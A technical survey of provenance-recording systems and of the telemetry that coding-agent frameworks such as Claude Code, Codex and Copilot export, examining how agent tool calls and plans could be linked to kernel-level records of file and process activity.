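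CPL's drawback is that it records only what programs disclose. An agent framework could use it to record T2 and its command, but `tidy.py` does not call the library, so the deletion of `old.csv` would not be recorded. CPL also applies PASSv2's cycle-avoidance rule only to the flows that programs report, so an edit by a program that does not report it would not produce a new version. As Macko and Seltzer acknowledge, PASSv2 could disclose a record if and only if the accompanying write succeeded. By contrast, a program using CPL writes to the file and to the database separately, so either write can fail alone.

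They also acknowledge that programmers may forget to disclose something or disclose it wrongly. In their slides, *Provenance in the Wild* (2012), they respond that some provenance is better than none, and that a later program can fill a gap by recording a connection to data further upstream.

Adding library calls to a program normally requires its source code. Gehani and Tariq, in *SPADE*, describe scientists at the research institute SRI International who processed mass-spectrometry data in MATLAB, a commercial program whose source was not available. SPADE is a background service that takes records from modules called reporters, each of which covers one source, such as Linux's audit log. For MATLAB, Gehani and Tariq wrote a reporter that creates a named pipe, a special file that passes whatever one program writes to another program that is reading. Anything that can write text to a file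 can use it, and SPADE's *Collecting provenance*, part of the project's documentation, still recommends it to people who want to send their own records. In SPADE's small language, an agent framework might describe part of T2 like this:

```
type:Process id:t2 tool:shell
type:Artifact id:s1 path:summary.csv
type:WasGeneratedBy from:s1 to:t2
```

The first two lines create nodes for the call and the file, and the third adds an edge from the file to the call that generated it. The sender chooses the identifiers, so these lines don't connect `t2` to process 4210. In SPADE, that connection is made by filters, which process records on their way to storage. One filter merges records from different reporters when they share a key such as a process number. Filters can also add an `isAbstractedBy` edge, for example from a function call to the operating-system process in which it ran. Either method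 would require the framework to include 4210 in its record of T2, and someone to configure a filter that matches on it.

SPADE can also lose records. Its first version made programs wait until it had stored each event. The second is faster because it puts events in a buffer and lets the program continue, but some events are lost when they arrive too quickly. Gehani and Tariq gave each reporter its own buffer to reduce the losses. The Linux reporter also excludes activity by the user account under which SPADE runs, according to SPADE's *Collecting system wide provenance on Linux with Audit*. If someone runs SPADE and a coding agent from the same account, the record will contain none of the agent's commands.

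### Parts of files, and files that move

The following year, a University of Cambridge group compared PASSv2's interface with CPL and found four situations that neither handled well. In *IPAPI*, Carata, Sohan and colleagues propose a replacement. Like CPL, it is a library that needs no kernel changes.

One situation arises when a single value in a file looks wrong. The older interfaces let a program create an object for that value, but offered no way to get from the value in the file back to the object. IPAPI's `map` function attaches an object to a range of positions within the file. (If someone later inserts a line near the top, the positions after it shift and the ranges need correcting.)

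Another difficulty is that developers can label their records however they like, so a program that judges data quality, for example, can't interpret records from an unfamiliar source. IPAPI lets developers write plug-ins that translate one application's labels into those another program uses. Each pair of vocabularies may need its own plug-in, which brings back some of the problem that layering was supposed to avoid.

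The remaining two are more practical. Provenance in a central database is easily left behind when data moves to another computer, so IPAPI stores records beside the data, in repositories modelled on those of version-control systems such as Git. A tool called `prov` keeps the records correct when files move. Many programs already log what they did, so IPAPI's plug-ins can read those logs when someone runs a query, which spares developers from disclosing the same facts twice.

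Carata and colleagues tried the design on three programs connected by pipes. The first simulated a set of sensors, some of them faulty, the second filtered the readings, and the third plotted them. The group adapted all three programs, and the shell that started them, to disclose provenance. A user could then start from an implausible point on the plot and identify the sensor that had produced it, even though the programs had no information about one another and exchanged no files. The paper does not report timings or the number of lines changed.

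IPAPI can also record why a dependency exists, for example that a program read a certain input because a configuration file named it. In the tidied-folder example, such a record could state that `keep_days` determined the deletion of `old.csv`, which the kernel-level record can't establish. But only `tidy.py` could supply this record, and it could be false if the script is faulty or malicious. Carata and colleagues suggest checking disclosed records against observed ones.

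### Attaching records to kernel objects

Pasquier and colleagues built CamFlow as a Linux Security Module, which uses hooks that the kernel already provides for access-control software. Applications can add to CamFlow's provenance graph in two ways.

The more precise way is an interface that lets a program disclose its own nodes and edges and attach them to a kernel object, such as a file. The program identifies the object by its descriptor, the number the kernel returned when the program opened it. A descriptor is safer than a name because it still refers to the same file if another program renames it. CamFlow manages the identifiers and attaches the records to a specific version of the object. It also guarantees that these attachments create no cycles, but the program has to avoid cycles among its own records.

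An agent framework could easily use this for T1, because its own editing tool opens `config.yaml`. For T2, the framework has no descriptor for the files that `tidy.py` opens. It would probably have one for the pipe from which it reads the command's output, and it could attach T2 to that descriptor.

The other way needs no new code in programs that already keep a log. An administrator configures the program to write its log to a special file, `/sys/kernel/security/provenance/log`, which for the Apache web server means editing one line. CamFlow turns each log entry into a node and attaches it to the version of the process that wrote it. The process needs the Linux privilege `CAP_AUDIT_WRITE`, which programs started by ordinary users normally lack.

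Log entries make the graph easier to read, but they would not separate T2 from T3. The framework would log T2 at 5.00 seconds and T3 at 5.01, and CamFlow would attach both entries to process 4100. That process starts both commands afterward, so each command would trace back to both entries. A person could match the commands by reading the text, as in the original table, but the graph would contain no join key.

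### How the interfaces compare

StarFlow shares a row with PASSv2 because it used the same interface.

| System | Modified kernel? | Who assigns identifiers | Do data and provenance travel together? | How a file version is named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASSv2, StarFlow | Yes | PASSv2 | Yes, in one `pass_write` | Pnode number and version |
| CPL | No | The library | No, records go to a database | CPL's object identifier and version |
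| IPAPI | No | The library for the machine and program, the developer below that | Stored side by side, but not written in one operation | An object in a namespace; the paper specifies no version format |
| SPADE's pipe | No | The sending program | No, records go through the pipe | However the sender chooses |
| CamFlow | Yes | CamFlow | No, records go through a separate interface | Machine, boot and object identifiers, and a version |

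CamFlow's entry in the last column needs a qualification. With the sample settings in its documentation, CamFlow creates a new version only when it needs one to avoid a cycle. One version number may therefore cover several successive states of a file, so someone who wants to restore the exact contents from before a tool call would need a setting that creates versions more often.

How much each system changed the kernel had a large effect on how long it lasted. PASS changed 87 of Linux's existing files. Pasquier and colleagues, two of whom had worked on PASS or a similar recorder called Linux Provenance Modules, write that the developers of both projects eventually declared their code unmaintainable. The second version of PASS took more than two years, and Pasquier and colleagues estimate that about a third of the effort went into moving to a newer kernel. CamFlow changed nine files, and they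 moved it through several kernel releases with a few hours' work.

It is hard to confirm that any of these systems is still maintained in late 2026. CamFlow's documentation describes it as actively maintained, but it offers packages only for Fedora, and its source repository carries a warning that the code is an academic prototype. One of the packages, Cloudsmith's *kernel 6.0.5-200.camflow.fc36*, uses a Linux release from 2022. In July 2025 a catalogue of open-source projects, Ecosyste.ms' *CamFlow / camflow-dev*, listed the latest change as more than a year old, but its entry had not been updated for over a year either. SPADE's public repository lists 26 contributors and an overview paper from 2021, which suggests that it has lasted longer than most research software but doesn't show that it has been maintained recently. CPL looks dormant, since its repository had gone more than four years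 without a change by 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *ProvTools / prov-cpl*. The present state of IPAPI, which Carata and colleagues released as a base for experiments, is unclear, and PASSv2 is no longer maintained.

### Was the work too much for developers?

A pipe or a log file makes reporting provenance easier, but developers using any of these interfaces still have much the same work as they did with PASSv2. They must choose what to record, find where data passes between objects, and identify files in a form that the system can match.

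Few applications ever disclosed provenance, but the programming effort required was probably not the main reason. The PASS group had to re-engineer parts of Firefox, but other programs needed very little work. Macko and Seltzer added CPL to a database benchmarking tool by writing or changing about 270 lines out of 7,500, mostly by copying and pasting. Basic support in Kepler took them less than an hour, and linking it to files took one or two more lines for each kind of step that read or wrote them. These were favourable cases, because Macko and Seltzer had designed the library and could adapt Kepler's existing module for exporting provenance. Still, if effort had been the main obstacle, CPL would probably have spread much further than PASSv2, and there is little sign that it did.

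The systems' builders mostly give other reasons. Macko and Seltzer point to users who will not change their tools. Pasquier and colleagues, explaining why earlier whole-system recorders were not widely adopted, list slowdown, outdated kernels, too much data and designs tied to a single system. A developer who adapted a program to PASSv2 in 2009 would have served only the few people who ran its modified kernel.

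SPADE's history suggests that demand was also weak. Its first version went to a speech-technology project with experts from 15 universities and companies. Gehani and Tariq expected the project to use provenance to plan later steps in its workflows and to use certified records widely. But its applications generated their own metadata for planning, and the project made little use of certification. People did use SPADE to find bottlenecks and to check what a new release depended on. So these developers were willing to record what their programs did when they had an immediate use for it, but had less reason to report it to a general system whose value depended on other programs doing the same. The burden of disclosure was probably part of the explanation, but all this evidence comes from people who built provenance systems. A survey of developers who decided against disclosure would be a better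 test.

In 2009, disclosing the provenance of a scientist's work meant adapting the browser, the workflow program, the Python library and whatever else the scientist used. A coding agent may run thousands of different commands, but each request passes through the agent's framework, and a few frameworks serve a great many users. One change to a framework's code for carrying out tool calls would cover all of these requests for everyone who uses it. That code is also a convenient place to make the change because, unlike Firefox's file-writing code, it already has the request's identifier when it edits a file or starts a process.

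The framework's developers also have their own reasons to keep such records, since they already log tool calls and some let users undo edits. But adapting the framework doesn't change the programs it starts, so evidence that `old.csv` was deleted would still have to come from the observed record.

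## Can application events be matched to system calls without changing the application?

Few developers made their applications disclose provenance, but most had them write logs for other purposes. For example, a web server records each request, and a mail server records each message. Around 2020, security researchers began joining these logs to the operating system's audit log, a built-in record of selected system calls, to investigate attacks. They were mainly concerned with programs that run for days, such as browsers and servers, because false dependencies between inputs and outputs accumulate while a process runs.

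The researchers address this by splitting a process's activity into units of work, such as one web request or one browser tab, and connecting each output only to inputs in the same unit. The hard part is finding where each unit begins and ends.

### Asking the developer

One solution, used in *MPI* (Ma, Zhai and colleagues, 2017), is for a developer to annotate the data structure that represents a unit, such as the one Firefox keeps for each tab. MPI then analyses the program, finds the places where it switches between units, and inserts a special system call at each, so that the switches appear in the operating system's record. Most of the tested programs needed two or three annotations for each way of dividing the work. Firefox, for example, can be divided by tab, website or page.

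Earlier systems treated each pass through a program's main loop as a unit. This works for many servers, but the file-sharing program Transmission runs its loop about once a second, so a single download became thousands of units. MPI avoids this, but someone must identify which data structures matter. Alhanahnah, Ma and colleagues later automated that step in *autoMPI*.

MPI still requires a modified program, and a vendor may refuse to support software that someone else has altered. OmegaLog, ALchemist and UIScope were therefore designed to work with unmodified programs.

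### Recovering the order of log messages

OmegaLog relies on servers usually logging something whenever they handle a request. Hassan, Noureddine and colleagues (*OmegaLog*, 2020) examined 79 long-running Linux programs and found that 64 wrote useful messages inside their main loops, though 17 of these did so only at the detailed logging level meant for debugging. The other 15 included 12 of the 17 graphical programs. None of the PDF readers logged opening a file.

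Before any attack, OmegaLog analyses each program's compiled code in three steps:

1. It finds the functions that write log messages, by looking for standard logging libraries and for writes to `/var/log/`.
2. It recovers the text of each message. One message in OpenSSH is `PAM: password from user %.12s accepted`, where the program fills in a name. OmegaLog turns this into a pattern that accepts any name.
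3. It follows the possible paths through the code from one logging call to the next, and stores the orders in which the messages can appear.

The second step uses symbolic execution, which works through code with symbols in place of unknown values. When Hassan and colleagues tried this on the whole OpenSSH server, it used up 64 GB of memory without a conclusive result. OmegaLog therefore starts just before each logging call and works backwards only as far as necessary.

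A simple server might log "Server started", then "Accepted connection" and "Closed connection" any number of times, and finally "Server stopped". The stored order shows that the two middle messages form a loop, so OmegaLog can start a new unit after each "Closed connection". It can't split the record at every message. Redis, a database program, accepts a connection before logging it, for example, so a split at that message would leave the `accept` call outside its unit. OmegaLog looks for a message that comes before or after all the system calls in the loop. If there is none, it records which calls to expect beyond the boundary.

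While the program runs, a kernel module intercepts every `write` system call and picks out the log messages. It tags each message with the process ID, thread ID and time, then adds it to the same stream as the audit records. When threads are serving different users, the thread ID shows which messages belong together.

After an attack, OmegaLog reads this stream. It matches each message to the pattern that shares the most fixed words with it, and checks whether that message could have followed the previous one. If it could not have, OmegaLog searches further along the stored paths, because the analysis may have missed a message. Meanwhile, it collects the process's system calls. When it reaches a message that ends the loop, it closes the unit and attaches the messages to that unit in the provenance graph.

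Hassan and colleagues demonstrate this on an online shop where an attacker used a malicious database query to steal an administrator's password. The database's log contains the query but not the sender's address, and the web server's log doesn't contain the query because the attacker put it in the body of the request. The system calls connect the two programs but link the query to thousands of requests. The merged graph links the query to a single request and the address it came from.

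OmegaLog recovered at least 95% of the log messages in 12 of the 18 programs tested. The worst result was 31%, for the download tool `wget`, which passes its messages through a translation library that OmegaLog's analysis could not handle. With those calls removed, the figure rose to 98%. The analysis took more than an hour for the database PostgreSQL, but it only has to run once for each version of a program. Programs ran 4% slower on average with OmegaLog than with ordinary logging and auditing.

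There is less evidence about OmegaLog's accuracy. Hassan and colleagues checked the graphs from three attacks by hand but did not measure how often OmegaLog puts a system call in the wrong unit. They acknowledge that it can't separate requests if a program handles several asynchronously and logs a message only at the end of each, because the requests' system calls are mixed together.

### Matching on shared details

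Browsers mix their work in this way. *ALchemist* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) handles this by looking for details that appear in both logs, such as a file name or a network address. A parser for each program converts its log entries into a common form with 20 fields, including the time, process, file and address and, where the log supplies them, the unit and the "transaction". In Firefox, a transaction is a piece of work that the browser assigns to one of its threads.

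ALchemist then applies 135 rules written in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. The most important can be paraphrased as follows:

- An application event matches an audit event if both have the same process number, the same kind of action and nearly the same time, and involve the same file or the same network address and port.
- Two application events belong to the same unit if they share a unit or transaction number, or if one started the other's transaction.
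- Two audit events belong to the same unit if the application events they match do.
- An audit event that matches nothing joins the unit of the audit event before it.

In one of the ALchemist paper's examples, a user opens CNN's home page in tab A, and the page requests a script from another site. Before the script arrives, the user opens a news story in tab B. A single Firefox thread requests the script, requests and receives an image for tab B, and then receives the script, which later reads a file called `secret.txt`. The audit log doesn't connect that read to either tab. Firefox's own log records that tab A requested the script and that this request started a chain of transactions that saved the script, ran it, and eventually read the file. ALchemist follows this chain and assigns the read to tab A.

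To measure ALchemist's accuracy, Yu and colleagues opened copies of ten websites in Firefox one at a time to learn which events belonged to which site, then opened all ten together. Of ALchemist's attributions, 99.7% were correct, and it found 96.8% of those it should have found. Some of its mistakes involved the backup files in which Firefox saves its session. ALchemist attributed updates of these files to whichever tab had been active, rather than to the browser itself. It made no mistakes on any of the web and file-transfer servers tested in the same way.

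Yu and colleagues also staged 14 attacks over a week on machines in ordinary use. On average, ALchemist's attack graphs had a precision of 92.8% (the share of their audit records that belonged there) and a recall of 99.6% (the share of relevant records they included). ALchemist slowed programs by 1.1% and increased audit log storage by 6.8%. For Firefox, it increased storage by 7.1%, compared with 18.2% for MPI.

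Yu and colleagues could not obtain OmegaLog's code, so they compared ALchemist with their own version of it. That version could not handle six attacks that involved background activity, and it averaged 90.7% precision on the other eight. ALchemist averaged 92.8% on all 14 attacks and about 95% on those eight, so its lead on the attacks both could handle is about four percentage points rather than two. This lead applies to the original OmegaLog only if the rewritten version performs like it.

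They also tested their own version of NoDoze, which shortens graphs by keeping only unusual events. It had 86.4% precision and 90.8% recall. In one attack it left out the Yahoo Mail connection through which the malicious file had arrived, because the browser often connected to Yahoo Mail. A method based on shared details doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't depend on how common an event is.

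ALchemist needs someone to write and maintain a parser for each program. Yu and colleagues argue that log formats rarely change, and their survey mostly supports this. They had to change 52 of 719 patterns between versions of Firefox from 2015 and 2018, but 41 of 64 for LibreOffice.

### Matching clicks to system calls

Graphical programs that log little still have to display their windows. Operating systems provide accessibility services through which screen readers find out what is on the screen, and Yang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *UIScope*, use the one in Windows to record clicks, selections and changes of focus, along with the text and buttons in the window. For system events they use Windows' built-in tracing. UIScope joins the two with a pair of rules:

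1. A system event belongs to the most recent interface event in the same program.
2. If the event concerns a file or connection that the program opened earlier, it belongs to the interface event that was current at that time.

In the paper's example, an office worker, Bob, is downloading a program when he follows a link in a phishing email. The page shows a "Get iPad" button with an invisible bank-transfer button on top of it, and he clicks. Data for the download keeps arriving after the click, but the second rule keeps it separate from the click because its connection was already open. Unlike a system-call log or the bank's records, the recorded window also contains both buttons in the same position, which suggests that Bob was tricked into sending the money.

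The first rule assumes that a program does its work soon after a click. Yang and colleagues checked this by loading 436 popular websites in Chrome and leaving each untouched for an hour. About 71% opened no new connections after the first minute.

On 12 programs with little background activity, such as text editors and PDF readers, the first rule alone matched 97.4% of system events to the right interface event, and both rules matched 99.97%. The second rule helped most with parallel file transfers, raising the figure for FileZilla uploads from 80% to 100%.

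UIScope had more trouble with Chrome. It made 95.5% of the correct attributions with ten websites loaded 20 seconds apart, but only 86.6% with 30 websites loaded 30 seconds apart. Most of the errors came from pages that waited in the background and then opened a new connection while the user was looking at something else. UIScope still found the cause of all six attacks that Yang and colleagues simulated. Recording the interface slowed most programs by less than 1%, although FileZilla, which has its own accessibility code, slowed by 19%. On seven computers in everyday use, the extra logs took up about 3 MB an hour.

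*Visible Forensic Investigation for Android Applications by Using Attack Scenario Reconstruction* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2021) also uses interface events, on phones. *SemFlow*, another system for adding meaning to system events, starts from the objection that matching by time becomes inaccurate when several background activities run in parallel. *PalanTír* (Zeng, Zhang and Liang, 2022) uses hardware support to get finer detail about what a program did.

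### Applying the methods to an agent

An agent framework's log is easier to interpret than most of the logs above. Its entries are already structured, so there is no need to recover message formats from compiled code.

The order of the entries is harder to predict. OmegaLog's analysis might find the loop in which a framework queries the model and runs the tools it requests, but the model chooses each next tool, so the order of tool calls isn't in the framework's code. The analysis also works only on programs compiled from C or C++, while many agent frameworks use Python or JavaScript. OmegaLog needs the order of messages to find where units begin and end, but a framework can mark these boundaries directly by logging the start and result of each call under the same identifier.

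Overlapping tool calls are harder to match. Many frameworks are asynchronous, so one thread can start a job and work on another while it waits for the first to finish. In the tidied-folder example, process 4100 logs the start of T2 and then of T3 before it launches either command. If one thread does all this, OmegaLog adds the same process and thread numbers for both calls. The table shows where each system's rules would assign the work if tool calls replaced requests, tabs and clicks.

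| What process 4100 does | Actual call | OmegaLog | ALchemist | UIScope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes `config.yaml` | T1 | T1 | T1 | T1 |
| Starts 4210, for `tidy.py` | T2 | T2 | T2, with an added rule | T3 |
| Starts 4220, for `check.py` | T3 | T2 | T3, with an added rule | T3 |

All three get T1 right, because nothing else is happening at the time. After that, OmegaLog and UIScope make opposite mistakes. OmegaLog closes a unit at the first message that ends one. Here that message is T2's result at 5.30 seconds, so the unit includes everything since T1. UIScope assigns both processes to T3 because T3 is the most recent call when they start. Its rules assume that only one action happens at a time, which is true of a person but not of a framework running two agents.

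ALchemist comes closest, but the rules Yu and colleagues published would not be enough. They match files and addresses within one process, whereas T2's log entry contains only a command, which the audit log records under a child process. An added rule could compare the command in each tool call with the commands of process 4100's new child processes. This would distinguish `tidy.py` from `check.py`, but not two identical commands. ALchemist would also wrongly assign the write to `session.log` just after T1 to T1's unit, because the write matches no tool call. It makes the same mistake with Firefox's backup files.

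UIScope's second rule may be the most useful one for agents. Applied to processes, it requires a correct match only when the process starts, because process lineage then connects everything the command does to the same call. If the sub-agent had begun T3 a tenth of a second later, process 4210 would already have been running, and UIScope's rules would have assigned both commands correctly even though they then ran at the same time. But a model can request several tools in one reply, and a framework may then start them almost together.

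The published accuracy figures come from tests on servers, browsers and office programs, so they are weak evidence of how often this would go wrong. Yu and colleagues' test with ten websites would be simple to adapt. A researcher could run a set of tool calls one at a time, note which system calls each one made, and then run them all together. The tool calls would have to be replayed from a recording, because the model might make different ones the second time.

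MPI's approach could separate T2 from T3 even on a single thread, because the framework would make a special system call whenever it switched between them. The security researchers avoided modifying applications because they were investigating other people's software. Someone auditing a closed agent product is in the same position, and tools such as AgentSight try to infer the link from outside. A framework's own developers can modify it to record the link directly.

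## What do agent frameworks already record about tool calls and plans?

Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot can export records of their activity, mostly in OpenTelemetry's format. According to their makers' documentation, these records cover tool calls well but plans unevenly, and contain almost nothing that a kernel uses to identify a process or a version of a file. With tracing switched on, Claude Code also gives every shell command it runs an identifier for the tool call that launched it.

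### Claude Code's tree of spans

Claude Code can export metrics (running totals, such as tokens used), events (log entries for single occurrences) and traces. All three are off by default. Tracing is in beta, so span names may change between releases.

Anthropic's *Monitoring* reference page describes the tree of spans in a Claude Code trace. Each user prompt starts an `interaction` span. Under it, Claude Code adds an `llm_request` span for each request to the model and a `tool` span for each tool call. Each `tool` span has two child spans, `blocked_on_user` for the wait for permission and `execution` for the time the tool runs. Separating them is useful because a user may take ten minutes to approve a command, and the tool can change files only during `execution`.

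To hand work to a sub-agent, the model calls a tool named Agent, and the sub-agent's own spans nest under that call. If Claude Code had tidied the data folder, its trace would look roughly like this, with the delegation itself as a fourth tool call that the original example left out:

```
interaction
├── llm_request
├── tool: Edit (T1)
│   ├── blocked_on_user
│   └── execution
├── tool: Agent
│   ├── llm_request (sub-agent)
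│   └── tool: Bash (T3)
│       ├── blocked_on_user
│       └── execution
├── llm_request
└── tool: Bash (T2)
    ├── blocked_on_user
    └── execution
```

The nesting separates the two agents, which process lineage could not do. The `agent_id` also separates them, because only the sub-agent's spans have one.

Model requests and tool calls are siblings in the tree, so it does not show which model reply contained which tool call. Claude Code's events can be used to match them because, according to Anthropic, each tool event since version 2.1.310 has included the `request_id` of the reply that contained the call, and the `llm_request` span includes the same value.

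Claude Code emits two events for each completed call. It emits `tool_decision` when a call is allowed or refused, and `tool_result` when the tool finishes. `tool_result` records whether the call succeeded, how long it took, and the size of its input and output. A refused call has no `tool_result`. Both events and the tool and execution spans carry `tool_use_id`, the identifier given to the call in the model's reply.

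The decision event does not always show exactly how a call was authorised. Its `source` field can name the user or a hook (a command that a user has set Claude Code to run at certain moments), but it can also be `config`, which may mean a saved rule, the current permission mode, an automatic classifier or a permission that the user granted earlier in the session. A separate field gives the classifier's verdict. The permission step can also rewrite a call's arguments. The decision event and `tool_result` may then show different commands for the same call, and the one in `tool_result` should be the one that ran.

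Every Claude Code event has a `session.id` by default and a `prompt.id`, which groups the events that followed from one prompt. Events also have a sequence number, but it restarts whenever a new process resumes the session. Anthropic therefore advises sorting by time and using the sequence number only to break ties.

### An identifier that reaches the command

The detail most useful for linking is an environment variable, one of the named text values that a program receives when it starts. When tracing is active, Claude Code gives each Bash or PowerShell command a variable called `TRACEPARENT`, which contains the trace context of the tool's execution span. For the two commands in the example it might look like this:

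```
4210 (T2)  00-5f2d8c1ab3e94760a1c2d3e4f5061728-9a41c07be25d3f68-01
4220 (T3)  00-5f2d8c1ab3e94760a1c2d3e4f5061728-1be7d2904c6fa835-01
```

The first two digits give the format's version and the last two hold flags. The long number identifies the trace, which both calls share because they follow from the same prompt. The 16-digit number identifies the span, which differs between the calls and would still differ if both agents had run `make`.

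Anthropic intended the variable to let programs that report their own spans attach them to the right tool call. `tidy.py` reports no spans, but a new process on Linux normally receives a copy of its parent's environment, so process 4211 would inherit the variable from the shell, 4210, even though neither uses it. The variable could therefore serve as a join key if something recorded the environment of each new process.

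The number identifies a span, so a reader has to look up that span to get the `tool_use_id`. If the span was never stored, the number can't be used to find the `tool_use_id`.

Several conditions apply:

- Someone must set `CLAUDE_CODE_ENABLE_TELEMETRY=1` and `CLAUDE_CODE_ENHANCED_TELEMETRY_BETA=1`, and choose where to send the traces.
- By default, Claude Code must be using Anthropic's own model endpoint. Claude Code also puts the trace context in its requests to the model, and some proxies reject headers they do not recognise, so it stops doing this when a user sets a different address. Anthropic applies the same switch to shell commands for consistency. A company that routes model requests through its own proxy therefore loses the variable too, unless it sets `CLAUDE_CODE_PROPAGATE_TRACEPARENT=1`.
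- The tool must be a shell command. T1 runs inside process 4100 and starts no new process, so there is nothing to receive the variable.

Tools can also come from servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside programs. Claude Code adds the trace context to MCP requests sent over HTTP, under the same endpoint condition. Anthropic describes no equivalent for MCP servers that run as local programs. Those are the servers whose file activity would go through the user's kernel.

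Claude Code does not pass any environment variables that begin with `OTEL_` to its subprocesses, including the telemetry address. A program that reports spans would therefore inherit the identifier of its parent span but not the address to send its own spans to, so the user has to supply that address in the command.

When an application starts Claude Code through the Agent SDK, Claude Code reads the trace context from the `TRACEPARENT` environment variable and makes the whole interaction a child of the application's span. Interactive sessions ignore the variable to avoid picking up a stray value from a container or build system.

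### What can be missing

By default, Claude Code does not export prompts, tool arguments or file contents. The span for T2 would show that the Bash tool ran, when it ran and for how long. It would name the program only if the program is on a fixed list that includes `git` and `npm`. The export would omit the command `python3 tidy.py` and the path `config.yaml` from T1, so the extra rule suggested for ALchemist would have no command to compare.

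Setting `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS=1` adds commands and file paths. `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT=1` adds shell command output, up to 60 KB by default, but only when the tool returns successfully. If `tidy.py` deleted `old.csv` and then crashed in a way that Claude Code treated as an error, the trace would omit the call's output. `tool_result` would still record the failure, with the full error message if `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` was enabled.

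Records can also be lost before they are exported. According to Anthropic's guide to monitoring the Agent SDK, Claude Code collects traces and events in batches and sends them every five seconds by default. On a normal exit it tries to send what remains, but gives up after a short time if the collector is slow. If someone kills the process, the current batch is lost. T2 and T3 start and finish within about a third of a second, so a badly timed kill could remove both calls from the framework's record while leaving the deletion in the kernel's. OpenTelemetry exports a span when it ends, so a long command that is still running when the framework stops never gets a finished execution span, whatever the batch interval.

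By default, Claude Code does not report failed exports. If the collector is unreachable, Claude Code drops the data and the agent keeps running. An application can receive these errors by setting `CLAUDE_CODE_OTEL_DIAG_STDERR=1`. Without that setting, the gap in the record looks the same as a period when the agent did nothing.

A repository's settings file can also turn off an exporter. Claude Code ignores settings in these files that would turn telemetry on or redirect it, but applies those that set an exporter to `none`. An administrator can prevent this by setting the exporter in managed settings.

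Metrics and events do not include the name of the machine on which a session ran. If a company pools records from many computers, each computer may have a process 4210. To tell these processes apart, an administrator would have to add a machine name to each computer's telemetry settings.

Event types and field names can also change between releases. Anthropic removed the `safety_event` event type in version 2.1.312, and it warns that fields shared between its telemetry and its saved session transcripts may stop matching in any release.

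### Copilot, Codex and the shared conventions

GitHub offers its Copilot agent to other developers through a software kit that runs Copilot's command-line program and exchanges messages with it. GitHub's telemetry guide covers mostly the same material as Anthropic's, but adds that the program can write its trace to a local file as well as send it over a network. Content capture is a separate option.

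Copilot also passes on trace context, but to the functions that developers write as tools for their applications. When the model calls such a tool, its function receives the trace context of the call. In Python, Go and .NET the kit restores the context automatically or supplies it ready to use, and in Node.js the function receives `traceparent` as plain text. A developer whose function starts a command could copy that text into the command's environment. GitHub's guide does not describe Copilot doing this for the shell commands Copilot runs itself.

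Codex's OpenTelemetry export is also off by default. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, as of May 2026 its events include `codex.tool_decision` and `codex.tool_result`, which carry a `call_id` and correspond closely to Claude Code's events. The result event includes a snippet of the tool's output, whereas Claude Code omits output by default. Both Codex and Claude Code redact the user's prompts. Codex sends events in batches and tries to send any that are left when it shuts down.

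Codex can also export traces, but they are harder to read as a tree. Comet, which sells monitoring software, tells its customers to expect many short internal traces from each session and to look for the `codex.*` events inside particular spans.

OpenAI describes no equivalent of `TRACEPARENT` for the commands Codex runs, but users can control which environment variables those commands receive. One of OpenAI's example policies passes on only `PATH` and `HOME`, which would remove any trace context that another program had set before Codex started.

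OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are meant to make such records comparable by using the same names everywhere. According to Honeycomb, another monitoring company, they define two kinds of span for invoking an agent, one for an agent that runs remotely and one for an agent in the same process. The second fits a sub-agent inside process 4100. Claude Code follows the conventions only in part. It uses its own span names but repeats some values under the shared attribute names, so `tool_use_id` also appears as `gen_ai.tool.call.id`. Honeycomb shows its customers how to rename attributes from tools that don't follow the conventions. The conventions are still changing, and at least one attribute for token counts has a new name.

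Under OpenTelemetry's MCP conventions as of early 2026, the client puts the trace context in the MCP message's `_meta` field, so it can travel over a local pipe to servers that HTTP headers cannot reach. The server must still read the context and report a span, and the kernel handles the message only as bytes passing through the pipe.

### Plans

Claude Code's telemetry has no event for a change to the agent's task list. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists hook events for task changes (`TaskCreated` and `TaskCompleted`) and for delegation (`SubagentStart` and `SubagentStop`), but users have to write their own hooks to log them. Because the model creates a task by calling the `TaskCreate` tool, the creation should also appear in the trace as an ordinary tool call. If tool details are on, the matching `tool_result` event includes the call's arguments, with long values truncated.

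Codex reports more about plans, but outside OpenTelemetry. OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, as it stood in April 2026, describes the messages that Codex sends to client programs such as code editors. One of them, `turn/plan/updated`, contains the agent's whole plan each time the agent shares or changes it. An entry might be:

```
{ "step": "Run the tidy script", "status": "inProgress" }
```

Each plan step has a status of `pending`, `inProgress` or `completed`, but no identifier. If "Remove old files" becomes "Archive old files" in the next update, comparing the two lists does not show whether the agent reworded the step or replaced it.

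Codex describes delegation in another message, `collabToolCall`, which names the conversation that sent the work and can include the prompt and the receiving conversation. The prompt, when included, preserves the instructions that the sub-agent worked from. These messages can be used later only if the client stores them, and the client can opt out of receiving some of them.

| Plan event | Claude Code | Codex |
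|---|---|---|
| Step created | `TaskCreated` hook, and a call to `TaskCreate` | `turn/plan/updated` |
| Step started or changed | No dedicated hook or telemetry event | `turn/plan/updated` |
| Step finished | `TaskCompleted` hook | `turn/plan/updated` |
| Work delegated | Nested spans, `SubagentStart` hook | `collabToolCall` |
| Sub-agent finished | `SubagentStop` hook, `subagent_completed` event | Status in `collabToolCall` |

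GitHub's telemetry guide mentions no plan events. Copilot's kit also streams session events to the application, but the guide discusses these events only as a way to work out costs.

None of this documentation describes a field that assigns a tool call to a plan step. With Codex, one could assign a command to whichever step was `inProgress` when it started, but this is the same as UIScope's first rule and fails in the same way when two steps overlap. The model also sets the status, so `completed` means only that the agent marked the step as done.

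### The fields a join would need

Matching a tool call to the kernel's record by process ID also requires the process's start time, because Linux reuses process IDs. For T1, which starts no process, knowing which thread did the work would narrow the search, and the file's identity and version would determine the match. The file's path alone would be weaker evidence.

OpenTelemetry defines `process.pid` for process IDs, but Anthropic does not list it among Claude Code's fields. In Codex, `threadId` identifies a conversation, not an operating-system thread. Codex also has a separate interface for running single commands, where a client uses a `processId` to send further input to the command. OpenAI does not describe this as the kernel's process ID.

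The closest thing to a file version in any of these records is a Git commit identifier. When a shell command in Claude Code successfully makes a commit and tool details are on, `tool_result` includes this identifier, which determines the contents of every file in the commit. Codex's record of an edit gives the file's path and the changed lines. This is enough to check the edit against the file afterwards, but it does not identify the version the edit produced.

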